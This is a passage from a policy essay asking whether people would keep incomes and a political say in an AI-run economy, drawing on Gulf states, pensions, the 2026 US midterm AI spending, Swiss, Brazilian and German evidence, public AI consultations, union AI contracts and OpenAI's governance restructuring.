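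Rulers can also take benefits away without asking anyone. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in 2016, when oil prices were low, and restored them seven months later amid widespread discontent. In 2020 it ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its value-added tax to 15%. Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. It promised many of these women that they would keep their benefits, but the women have no way to enforce that promise.

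The Gulf example fits the claim that rulers raise and cut payments at their discretion and decide who receives them. It does not support the stronger prediction that payments stop once rulers no longer need people's work or taxes.

In Norway, all men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before the first large oil discovery in 1969. Parliament could therefore decide what to do with the money before anyone had grown powerful by controlling it. But Norway is only one country, and it also had honest officials, strong unions and a productive economy apart from oil. Most of its citizens still work and pay taxes, so its government has always depended on them.

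| | Saudi Arabia | Norway | A country living on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first receives the income | A company the state controls | The state and private companies | Mostly private companies, unless the state steps in |
| Whether the economy needs citizens' work | Partly, since foreigners do much of it | Yes | Less and less |
| Who protects the government | Human soldiers and police | Human soldiers and police | Possibly machines |
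| When citizens gained a national vote | They have none | Before oil | Before AI, in today's democracies |

The last row is the most reassuring for people in democracies. Andersen and Ross found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic, which is different from bringing down an existing democracy. On that evidence, AI income would be more likely to entrench the Chinese government than to end elections in the United States.

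The third row is a reason for caution. A Gulf ruler has to keep soldiers and officials loyal, and many of them have relatives who live on the state's benefits. A ruler with automated forces would lose that reason to be generous. AI could also let the whole economy run without employing people, whereas oil only frees the government from taxing them.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Democracies already pay a great deal to people who produce nothing for the market. On average, rich countries spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions and roughly 2% each on families with children and people with disabilities. If people needed economic leverage to keep their payments, pensions should have been among the first to be cut.

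The obvious explanation is that older people vote. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those under 25. Andrea Campbell, in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), argues that Social Security, the American public pension, itself made older people a political force by giving them the time and money to take part in politics and a benefit to defend. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, note that AARP, the large American association of older people, unlike most membership groups, tends to favor the same policies as the average citizen.

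Children are a useful comparison because they can't vote. The demographer Samuel Preston pointed out in 1984 that poverty among the elderly in the United States had fallen from about 25% to 15% between 1970 and 1982, while poverty among children had risen from about 15% to 22%. He attributed this partly to the votes of the old, but also to the support of working people, who favor pensions because they would otherwise have to keep their own parents and because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas they don't expect to become children again. More children were also growing up with one parent, which would have raised child poverty whatever the government did.

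Dictatorships pay pensions too. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures. Germany introduced public pensions in 1889, under an emperor, and kept them through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and the postwar democracy. This is probably the best evidence against the view that payments last only if recipients have power. But the program's survival did not protect recipients whom the government wanted to exclude. A decree of November 1941 extinguished the pension claims of German Jews who had fled or whom the regime had deported.

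Past contributions may protect pensions in any political system, because people feel they have earned the money. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly insisted on funding Social Security from workers' own contributions so that no later politician could abolish it. The protection is political rather than legal. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having once been a Communist and stopped his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions had given him no property right to it.

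Many disabled people have never been able to contribute, and they are too few to win an election, so their benefits depend more on other people's sympathy. Sympathy can be enough, as in 2025, when the British government gave up planned cuts to its main disability benefit after its own members of parliament revolted. Poor parents without jobs have had less success, though they can vote. After a 1996 American reform let states impose work requirements and time limits, the number of families receiving cash assistance for every 100 poor families fell from 68 to about 21 in 2020. Congress also fixed the program's main grant in dollars, so inflation has reduced its value ever since.

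Like pensioners, people replaced by AI would be numerous and able to vote, and many would have worked for years. But their children would never have contributed, and voters with jobs might regard the whole group as they regard the unemployed. A payment to everyone, including people who still work, would avoid that division. The comparison is a much weaker guide to owners who expect never to need the payment and have no relatives who do.

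### Do the rich get their way?

A vote protects people's payments only if governments respond to voters. Gilens and Page tested this with 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They also measured which side the powerful interest groups were on, using

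ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups against + 1),

where a group with only a mild opinion counts as half. The logarithm means that a tenth group on one side adds less than a second.

The average citizen's preferences predict policy fairly well when considered alone, but not when Gilens and Page also account for the preferences of the affluent and interest groups. With all three included, going from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raises the chance of a policy change by 76 percentage points, and the same shift among interest groups raises it by 56. Among average citizens, it raises the chance by 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

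The affluent people in the study had household incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. The study does not measure the influence of people who could pay for a political campaign on their own. Gilens and Page think the truly rich have even more influence than the affluent, and cite a survey in which the views of the top 2% were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent.

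The main statistical objection is that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes a policy followed. Bashir (2015) simulated data with this correlation in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of the trials, the method still estimated that average citizens had practically no influence.

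Bashir also looked at the 185 questions on which average citizens and the affluent were on opposite sides. Average citizens got their way 47% of the time. When interest groups sided against them, the affluent prevailed in 32% of cases and average citizens in 30%.

These figures rule out the popular claim that the rich almost always win, but they don't show that the two groups have equal influence. The government made only a third of the proposed changes, so whoever opposed a change usually won. Bashir notes that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens were more often the ones opposing change. If they opposed it in 60% of those cases, they would have won about 53% of the time even if the government had ignored both groups, slightly more than the 47% they actually won. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

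Social welfare policy is a partial exception. Bashir cites Gilens's earlier finding that it followed the wishes of low- and middle-income Americans more closely than other policy did, largely because of mass-membership groups. This fits the history of pensions and suggests that recipients of AI payments would need an organization as well as a vote.

### What AI money bought in 2026

In *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, Timcke (2025) argues that the rich can systematically outbid ordinary people for political influence, and that AI will make this worse unless governments redistribute the gains. The American elections of November 2026 were the first large test of what the AI industry could do with its money. The sums below cover spending to influence elections by people and companies with a stake in AI policy, not campaigns' spending on advertisements made with AI.

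Most of the money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the strategy as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

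A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not use the money for elections.

The table combines figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and leaves out money from the cryptocurrency industry.

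| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for Bores (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million, by different counts, for Darline Graham (mostly Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group) | Rogers lost |
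| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |

The New York race drew more AI money than any other. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future helped to defeat him even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter.

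After the primaries the networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that cryptocurrency groups also favor safe races, to reward loyal politicians and claim a high success rate. The largest of those groups backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races.

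On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may still have had an effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Several of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have done worse without the money. Fear of such spending can also keep legislators from proposing a law, which election results wouldn't show. White thinks this fear gives the cryptocurrency groups much of their power in Congress, and that their losses have weakened it.

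The AI industry was also divided, and it spent little compared with what it could afford. The $79 million is about 0.01% of what the five largest American technology firms were expected to invest in 2026. Owners who received most of a much larger national income could easily spend a thousand times as much.

Voters were also paying attention. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people are watching. The formula that links a basic income to capital returns would be much harder for voters to follow than a data center next to their town, and a small change to it could cost recipients more than any data center would.

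### What to expect from a country that lives on AI

The record gives people in established democracies some reason for confidence about the next decade or so. While many voters still work, and soldiers and officials are still human, a payment that goes to everyone would probably be about as safe as a public pension. Any losses would most likely be gradual. A government might add conditions that exclude unpopular people, narrow the definition of a citizen, or fail to raise the payment in line with the economy. Immigrants, and adults who have never had a job, would probably lose first.

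In a dictatorship with a large AI industry, people might receive generous payments for many years and still be unable to object when the ruler cut them. These cases are not a good precedent for countries that have to buy AI from abroad, because every payment came from a government that controlled the income or could tax it.

Researchers can compare rulers who needed their people more with rulers who needed them less, but they have no example of a ruler who did not need them at all. Judging from the Gulf, such a ruler might keep paying out of habit, pride or kindness, since a basic income would cost so little. But the Gulf payments may have lasted only because rulers there have always had something to fear, and a ruler with nothing to fear might stop paying. Both possibilities fit everything that has happened so far, and people who wait to find out which is right may by then be unable to respond.

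## What a say is worth and what it changes

People might value a say in decisions about AI for its own sake, even if their payments never stopped. A say might also change what owners and governments do, and it can protect the payments only by doing so. Most of the evidence on both points comes from laboratory games, Swiss cantons, Brazilian elections and German company boards, not from AI.

### Paying to stay in charge

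Someone who refuses to let a colleague choose an investment may enjoy being in charge, or may expect the colleague to choose badly. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives. One participant, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could hand that right to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, one that tended to suit the principal and one that tended to suit the agent. The holder also chose how much effort to pay for, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed.

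The principal had to name the lowest effort by the agent at which they would give up the right to decide. Both players committed to an effort before they knew who would decide, so naming a higher minimum could not make the agent work harder. The principal did best by naming the effort at which keeping the right and giving it up seemed equally good.

At that point each option amounted to a gamble with known odds. Later, Bartling and colleagues showed principals the same two gambles without mentioning the game, and found out how much certain money each was worth to them. Suppose a principal values their own gamble at 90 and the agent's at 105. The two seemed equally good when the first came with the right to decide, so

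90 + value of deciding = 105,

and deciding is worth 15. A dislike of risk affects both valuations, so it does not explain the gap.

On average, principals valued the agent's gamble 16.7% more than their own, about the same gap as in this example. Across ten versions of the game, most participants gave up money to stay in charge, and they gave up more when the stakes were higher. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment and confirmed the result for individuals. Teams valued deciding about as much as individuals did on average, but this ranged from very little in teams that agreed easily to a great deal in teams that quarreled.

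In the 100-person economy, restoring the workers' old incomes did not compensate them for any say they had lost. If the 16.7% preference applied there, each worker would need about 58 instead of 50 to be as well off as before. The cost would rise from 4.8% of the owner's income to 6.3%, which the owner could still easily afford.

But the figure may not apply to votes. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people pay to keep control because they value independence from others, power, or self-reliance. Only self-reliance explained why they paid. Casting one of 300 million votes offers hardly any self-reliance, unlike running a café. The experiments therefore support giving people control over their own work or computing power more than giving them a vote on a company's policy.

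### Votes and happiness in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws, block them or stop public spending by popular vote. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored the strength of these rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with how satisfied about 6,000 residents were with their lives in 1992. After they allowed for income, employment, age and other differences, the share of people who were "completely satisfied" was 2.8 percentage points higher for each extra point. Moving from the lowest income group to the next had about the same effect. Unemployment lowered the share by 21 points.

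People in the more democratic cantons might be happier because politicians follow their wishes more closely, or because they like taking part. Frey and Stutzer tried to separate these explanations by looking at foreigners, who live under the same policies but mostly cannot vote. Each additional point on the index was associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. If foreigners benefit from the policies as much as citizens do, taking part accounts for the other 2.4 points. But politicians who answer to citizens may well choose policies that suit citizens better. The difference between the two groups, when tested directly, was also not statistically significant by even the loosest standard the study used.

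Frey and Stutzer argue that democracy caused the happiness, because many of these rights date from the nineteenth century and have changed little in recent decades, so today's happy residents are unlikely to have created them. But an old cultural difference could still explain both the rights and the happiness. French-speaking cantons, for instance, have weaker direct democracy and less satisfied residents. Frey and Stutzer's result held up when they controlled for language. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust link after controlling for language, and no effect within language groups.

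The Swiss evidence therefore gives little reason to think that voting on more questions makes people happier. It also doesn't show how people would feel with no political say at all, since even Geneva, which had the lowest score, is a democracy.

### What people want from work and from AI policy

Many people may miss their jobs even if a government replaces their pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. The survey included an exercise to find the guaranteed income at which people would willingly leave their jobs. In Jacobs's model, that income is

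*T* = *M* + (*W* − *F*)/*a*,

where *M* is the person's salary, *W* is what the job gives them besides pay, *F* is what they would have without it, and *a* is the value of an extra unit of money.

Workers who mainly cared about pay typically wanted 70% of their salary to leave their jobs, and those who valued the work for its own sake wanted 80%. The last term is therefore negative for the typical worker in both groups, which suggests that free time is worth more to them than the purpose or company they find at work. But one worker in five would not leave even for 120%. A basic income might satisfy most people but leave a large minority feeling they had lost something.

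The survey's measures of what people value at work cover purpose, learning, contributing to society, belonging, socializing and recognition, but not influence over decisions. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to believe that the political system is rigged, and the difference was largest among those who valued more than pay. This is only a correlation, and a gloomy outlook may explain both beliefs.

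*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, separates policies that compensate workers, such as a basic income, from those that place conditions on the technology, such as limits on surveillance or a stronger voice for workers. Americans seem to want both. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,000 people could pick several policies. About 40% chose a tax on AI companies to fund a dividend for everyone, and 18% chose a ban on AI. In the same month, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI safety, but Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found that most Democrats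 and most Republicans want AI strictly regulated.

Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. We also can't tell from these answers whether people want to take part themselves, since someone who wants an off switch may be happy for a government agency to control it.

### Brazilian votes that began to count

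Many poor Brazilians had the right to vote but struggled to use it. In the early 1990s, 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note, yet voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. In 1998 the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its legislature alone. Officials did not count the many ballots that were blank or contained errors.

Brazil introduced electronic voting machines mainly to make counting faster and cheaper. The machines showed voters a photograph of the candidate and warned them if they had typed a number that did not exist. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, estimates that this gave about a tenth of Brazilian voters a vote that counted. There were not enough machines for everyone in 1998, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them,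 and the rest got them in 2002. In 1998, valid votes were much more common in municipalities just above the cutoff than in those just below it, particularly where more people were illiterate.

Fujiwara used this timetable to find out what the new votes changed. Suppose 80% of one state's voters live in municipalities above the cutoff, while only 20% of another state's voters do. The first state makes most of the switch in 1998, and the second makes most of it in 2002. If the new votes affect policy, it should change faster in the first state after the 1998 election and faster in the second after the 2002 election, a pattern that few other causes would produce.

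A complete switch to the machines raised health's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Poor Brazilians depend on public health care more than richer ones do. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. More educated mothers saw no such improvement. Less educated mothers also seem to have had more prenatal visits, but that result is weaker because, with only 27 states to compare, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time.

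*Free or fair elections?* points out that the voting machines also made it harder to add false votes during the count, but more attractive for people to vote twice. Politicians may therefore have responded partly to more honest counting. Either way, people who already had the right to vote gained influence because more of their votes were counted.

### German directors who can be outvoted

In many German companies, employees elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves major investments. Until 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats. A reform that year removed this requirement for corporations founded after August 10, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones.

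Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded up to two years before or after that date. After allowing for differences between the workers, they estimate that worker directors raised pay by 0.4% to 2.3%, depending on the method. None of these estimates is clearly different from zero, and the data rule out an effect much above 4%. Workers did not receive a larger share of the companies' income either.

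Owners' fears also proved exaggerated. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with a say would use up a company's assets and drive investors away. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, and produced 2 to 8% more per worker.

Other countries have had similar results. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that a 1991 Finnish law on worker representation raised pay slightly and productivity somewhat more, and that a recent study of large French companies reached similar conclusions. In Finland, each company negotiates the form of representation with its workers, who mostly receive information and a chance to comment. Jäger and Schoefer leave open whether such arrangements improve workers' sense of dignity, which someone who values a say for its own sake might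 consider more important than a raise.

### Why the Brazilian voters gained more

The Brazilian voters were a minority too, but politicians competed for their support. Suppose 90 voters are ranked from poorest to richest, and the middle of the ranking, between the 45th and 46th voters, decides the outcome. If ten poorer people gain an effective vote, the middle moves to between the 40th and 41st of the original 90. The newcomers shift policy towards what poorer people want, even though they are only a tenth of the voters.

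On a board with six shareholder directors and three worker directors, the six usually owe their seats to the same owners. If they vote together, the workers' votes never change the outcome. Those votes could matter if the shareholder directors split, or if workers had half the seats. Jäger and colleagues cite a study of the 1951 law that gave workers half the board seats in German coal, steel and mining companies. The study found that wages rose by about 6%. It compared whole industries, so something else may have raised wages, but the result fits the idea that a third of the seats is too few.

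| | Who gained a say | Their share of the power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian states | Less educated voters | About a tenth of the electorate | Health spending rose by about a third as a share of the budget |
| German stock corporations | Employees | A third of board seats | Little or no change in wages |
| German coal, steel and mining | Employees | Half of board seats | Wages about 6% higher in one study |
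| Finnish companies | Employees | Varies, but mostly information and consultation | Slightly higher pay and higher productivity |

The two groups also influenced different decisions. State legislators vote on the health budget, while German supervisory boards do not set wages directly. Many German workers also already had unions and works councils, which share decisions about matters such as working hours and monitoring. Jäger and Schoefer think these institutions may already solve many of the problems that board seats would address. The Brazilians whose ballots nobody counted had fewer alternatives. Where workers have no union or works council, a board seat might therefore change more than it does in Germany. But the effects were also small in France, where labor relations are much more hostile than in Germany.

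### Asking the public about AI

Companies and governments have begun to ask the public about AI but have kept the final decision. Unions, by contrast, have won binding agreements with employers.

| | Who took part | Who was missing | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | People abroad, and people unfamiliar with AI | Nobody |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | People in the rest of Europe | Nobody |
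| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | About 1,000 people from 19 countries | People who do not read English | Nobody |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents, 2025 | Several hundred people in the United States and India | People in other countries | Nobody |
| Video game contract, 2025 | Performers' union and game companies | Players, and developers outside the union | The companies that signed |
| Atlantic and Gulf ports contract, 2025 | Dockworkers' union and port employers | Importers, truck drivers and consumers | The port employers |
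| Politico arbitration, 2025 | Journalists' union and publisher | Readers | The publisher |

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, to let Americans write one. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers favored statements that both groups supported. The organizers also removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and reworded the rest as principles, which gave them considerable influence over the result.

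About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public version and found it less biased than a model trained on the company's version, and about equally capable. In 2024 it added a disability rights principle from the exercise to the constitution of Claude 3, a model it released. But its own staff wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

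OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025. Participants ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI itself decided which criticisms to accept, and it revised some passages.

At Stanford University's forum, people discussed in small groups how much AI agents should do without asking their users. The participating companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were free to ignore the advice they received. The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to recommend priorities for European AI policy. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, before the panel had finished.

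All four exercises could improve the details of a policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI did change some wording. But the organizers chose the questions, and none of the exercises let the public decide whether a company should build a more powerful model, how much risk it could take or who should receive the profits. Companies could easily improve the process by committing in advance to publish every recommendation and explain each one they reject. They would still be free to ignore the public, but doing so would be more embarrassing.

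*Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, a July 2026 essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that people whose lives AI is changing need real power over how companies develop and use it. It proposes starting with whom AI affects and how deeply, and suggests that workers whose jobs are under threat may have the most at stake. It opposes leaving these decisions to elected officials, even if the state owned the companies.

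### Agreements that workers can enforce

Some workers already have power of this kind. American video game performers went on strike for almost eleven months from July 2024, mainly over AI. Under the contract they approved in 2025, a company needs a performer's consent to create a digital replica of their voice or movements. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, which protects their bargaining power as well as their pay by stopping companies from using their replicas to produce new material.

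Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their new contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals, and employers must agree on staffing with the union before they introduce partly automated equipment. Unlike a citizens' panel, the union can stop a change it dislikes, at least until the contract expires in 2030.

Politico, an American news publisher, had promised in its contract with its journalists' union to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs, and to have humans oversee AI used in newsgathering. The union complained after the company published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and offered subscribers a tool that generated reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The journalists had a written rule and an independent arbitrator to enforce it,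 so they could hold the company to its promises without having to outvote anyone.

Workers win such agreements because employers still need their labor. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter the company's factories without an agreement between labor and management. That threat is serious only while people build the cars, so workers who want lasting control over automation have reason to negotiate early and to write rules that a court or arbitrator will enforce even once employers no longer need their labor.

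People not covered by a union contract depend on other protections. The performers' union had no reason to bargain over how games affect children, and the dockworkers' union did not represent the call-center worker in Manila.

### The case against broad participation

Most people know little about how AI works, so a citizens' panel could not easily judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is reliable. Supporters of participation reply that the public can choose goals and limits while experts choose the methods. Brazil's new voters got more money spent on health care without having to design a health service. Participants can also get help. Since 2021, a German works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI has been able to consult an expert at the employer's expense. The Stanford Social Innovation Review published a call for community-led governance of AI that includes funding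 for plain-language public education to address the same lack of knowledge.

Goals and methods are sometimes hard to separate, though. Experts are best placed to judge whether a project carries a 1% or a 10% risk of catastrophe, but their answer may determine whether people want to go ahead. Whoever picks the experts therefore has considerable power over the outcome. A panel is harder to steer if it hears from experts who disagree and can also call experts of its own choosing.

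Participation also takes time. The Politico ruling came more than a year after the first AI summaries appeared. A company that waited that long before each release would fall behind its competitors, and patients might wait longer for a useful medical tool. One solution is to consult people about rules instead of individual decisions. The public could settle in advance which test results should stop a release, and officials could apply the rule within a day. But a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next, so somebody would need to revise it regularly or have the power to depart from it in an emergency.

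Organized groups can take over an open process. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. AI makes it much easier to write comments that all look different. Choosing participants by lot prevents this, because nobody can enter fake people in the lottery. Some bias remains, since many people invited will say no, especially those who can't leave their jobs or children for a weekend.

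A union is itself an organized group. The dockworkers' restrictions protect their jobs but may make ports slower and imports more expensive for people who took no part in the negotiations. Defenders of such agreements can reply that shipping companies were well represented and had good reason to resist excessive costs. But that protects importers and shoppers only as far as their interests match the shipping companies'.

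Some information about AI is too dangerous to share with a thousand participants, such as details of how a model could help someone make a weapon or how to get around its safeguards. People can still decide how much danger they will accept without seeing these details. A smaller group with security clearance could check whether companies keep to that limit, much as committees of elected legislators oversee intelligence agencies. Those committees depend heavily on what the agencies choose to show them, and the smaller group could face the same problem with companies.

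Broad participation can also harm people who are always in the minority, or who have no vote. In 1959 Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and they did not approve it until 1971. Anthropic's exercise reduced this danger by favoring statements that both groups of voters supported, but a small minority within either group could still lose every time. Requiring agreement across groups also leaves the most divisive questions for the company to decide.

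Narrow control protects minorities no better than majority rule does, since an owner who can ignore the majority can also ignore minorities. Legal rights can protect minorities from both owners and majorities. In 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last Swiss canton to bar women from voting on cantonal matters, again refused to let women vote. Switzerland's highest court overruled the men later that year.

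## Money and control in AI companies and public stakes

The women of Appenzell Innerrhoden needed a court ruling to get the vote because male voters refused to give it to them. People who depend on an AI company can be in a similar position, since the company's charter determines who chooses its directors, and a share of the profits may not include a say in that choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each divide money and control differently.

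### OpenAI and the price of control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. OpenAI capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they had put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

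The OpenAI board's formal power depended on employees who could leave. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its subsidiary. The subsidiary would become a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI argued that investors would provide the huge sums it needed only if they received ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own a minority of the company and fund work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion.

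Critics objected that no payment could replace the power the nonprofit would give up. Encode, an advocacy group, told a federal court that month that giving up control would harm the public however much the nonprofit was paid. The nonprofit existed to protect everyone AGI might affect, and a well-funded hospital program would not help it stop a dangerous release.

The objection mattered because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore legally represented the call-center worker in Manila, but only Delaware's voters could elect the person who held that office.

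In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge but confirmed it would remove the profit caps. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted it was meeting all its legal obligations. The two states conditionally accepted a revised plan in October.

### What the OpenAI Foundation received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a *warrant*, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

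Whether this was a good trade for the old claim on profits depends on how successful AI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors collect $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit had a 2% stake until the caps were reached, the figure the press reported in 2023.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
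| $1.3 trillion | $300 billion | $338 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The trillion is invented because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps. The table also leaves out the warrant, but it still shows what the public may have lost. The caps would have paid most in a world where AI had transformed the economy and many people no longer earned wages.

The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors as long as it holds this stock, and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or most of its assets, or weaken the Class N rights. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee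 of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but appoints no board members (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

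Other shareholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote, and they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal and every share counted equally, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. If a director were removed, the foundation would choose the replacement.

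*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The foundation no longer has a special right to govern AGI. The directors can weigh profits against the mission on matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying. The coalition also fears that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed, since the company would have to grow from about $500 billion to $5 trillion within 15 years for it to pay off.

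The coalition's main worry is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they could dismiss few company directors other than themselves. The states required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a partial counterexample, but it did not last, which supports Weissman's doubt.

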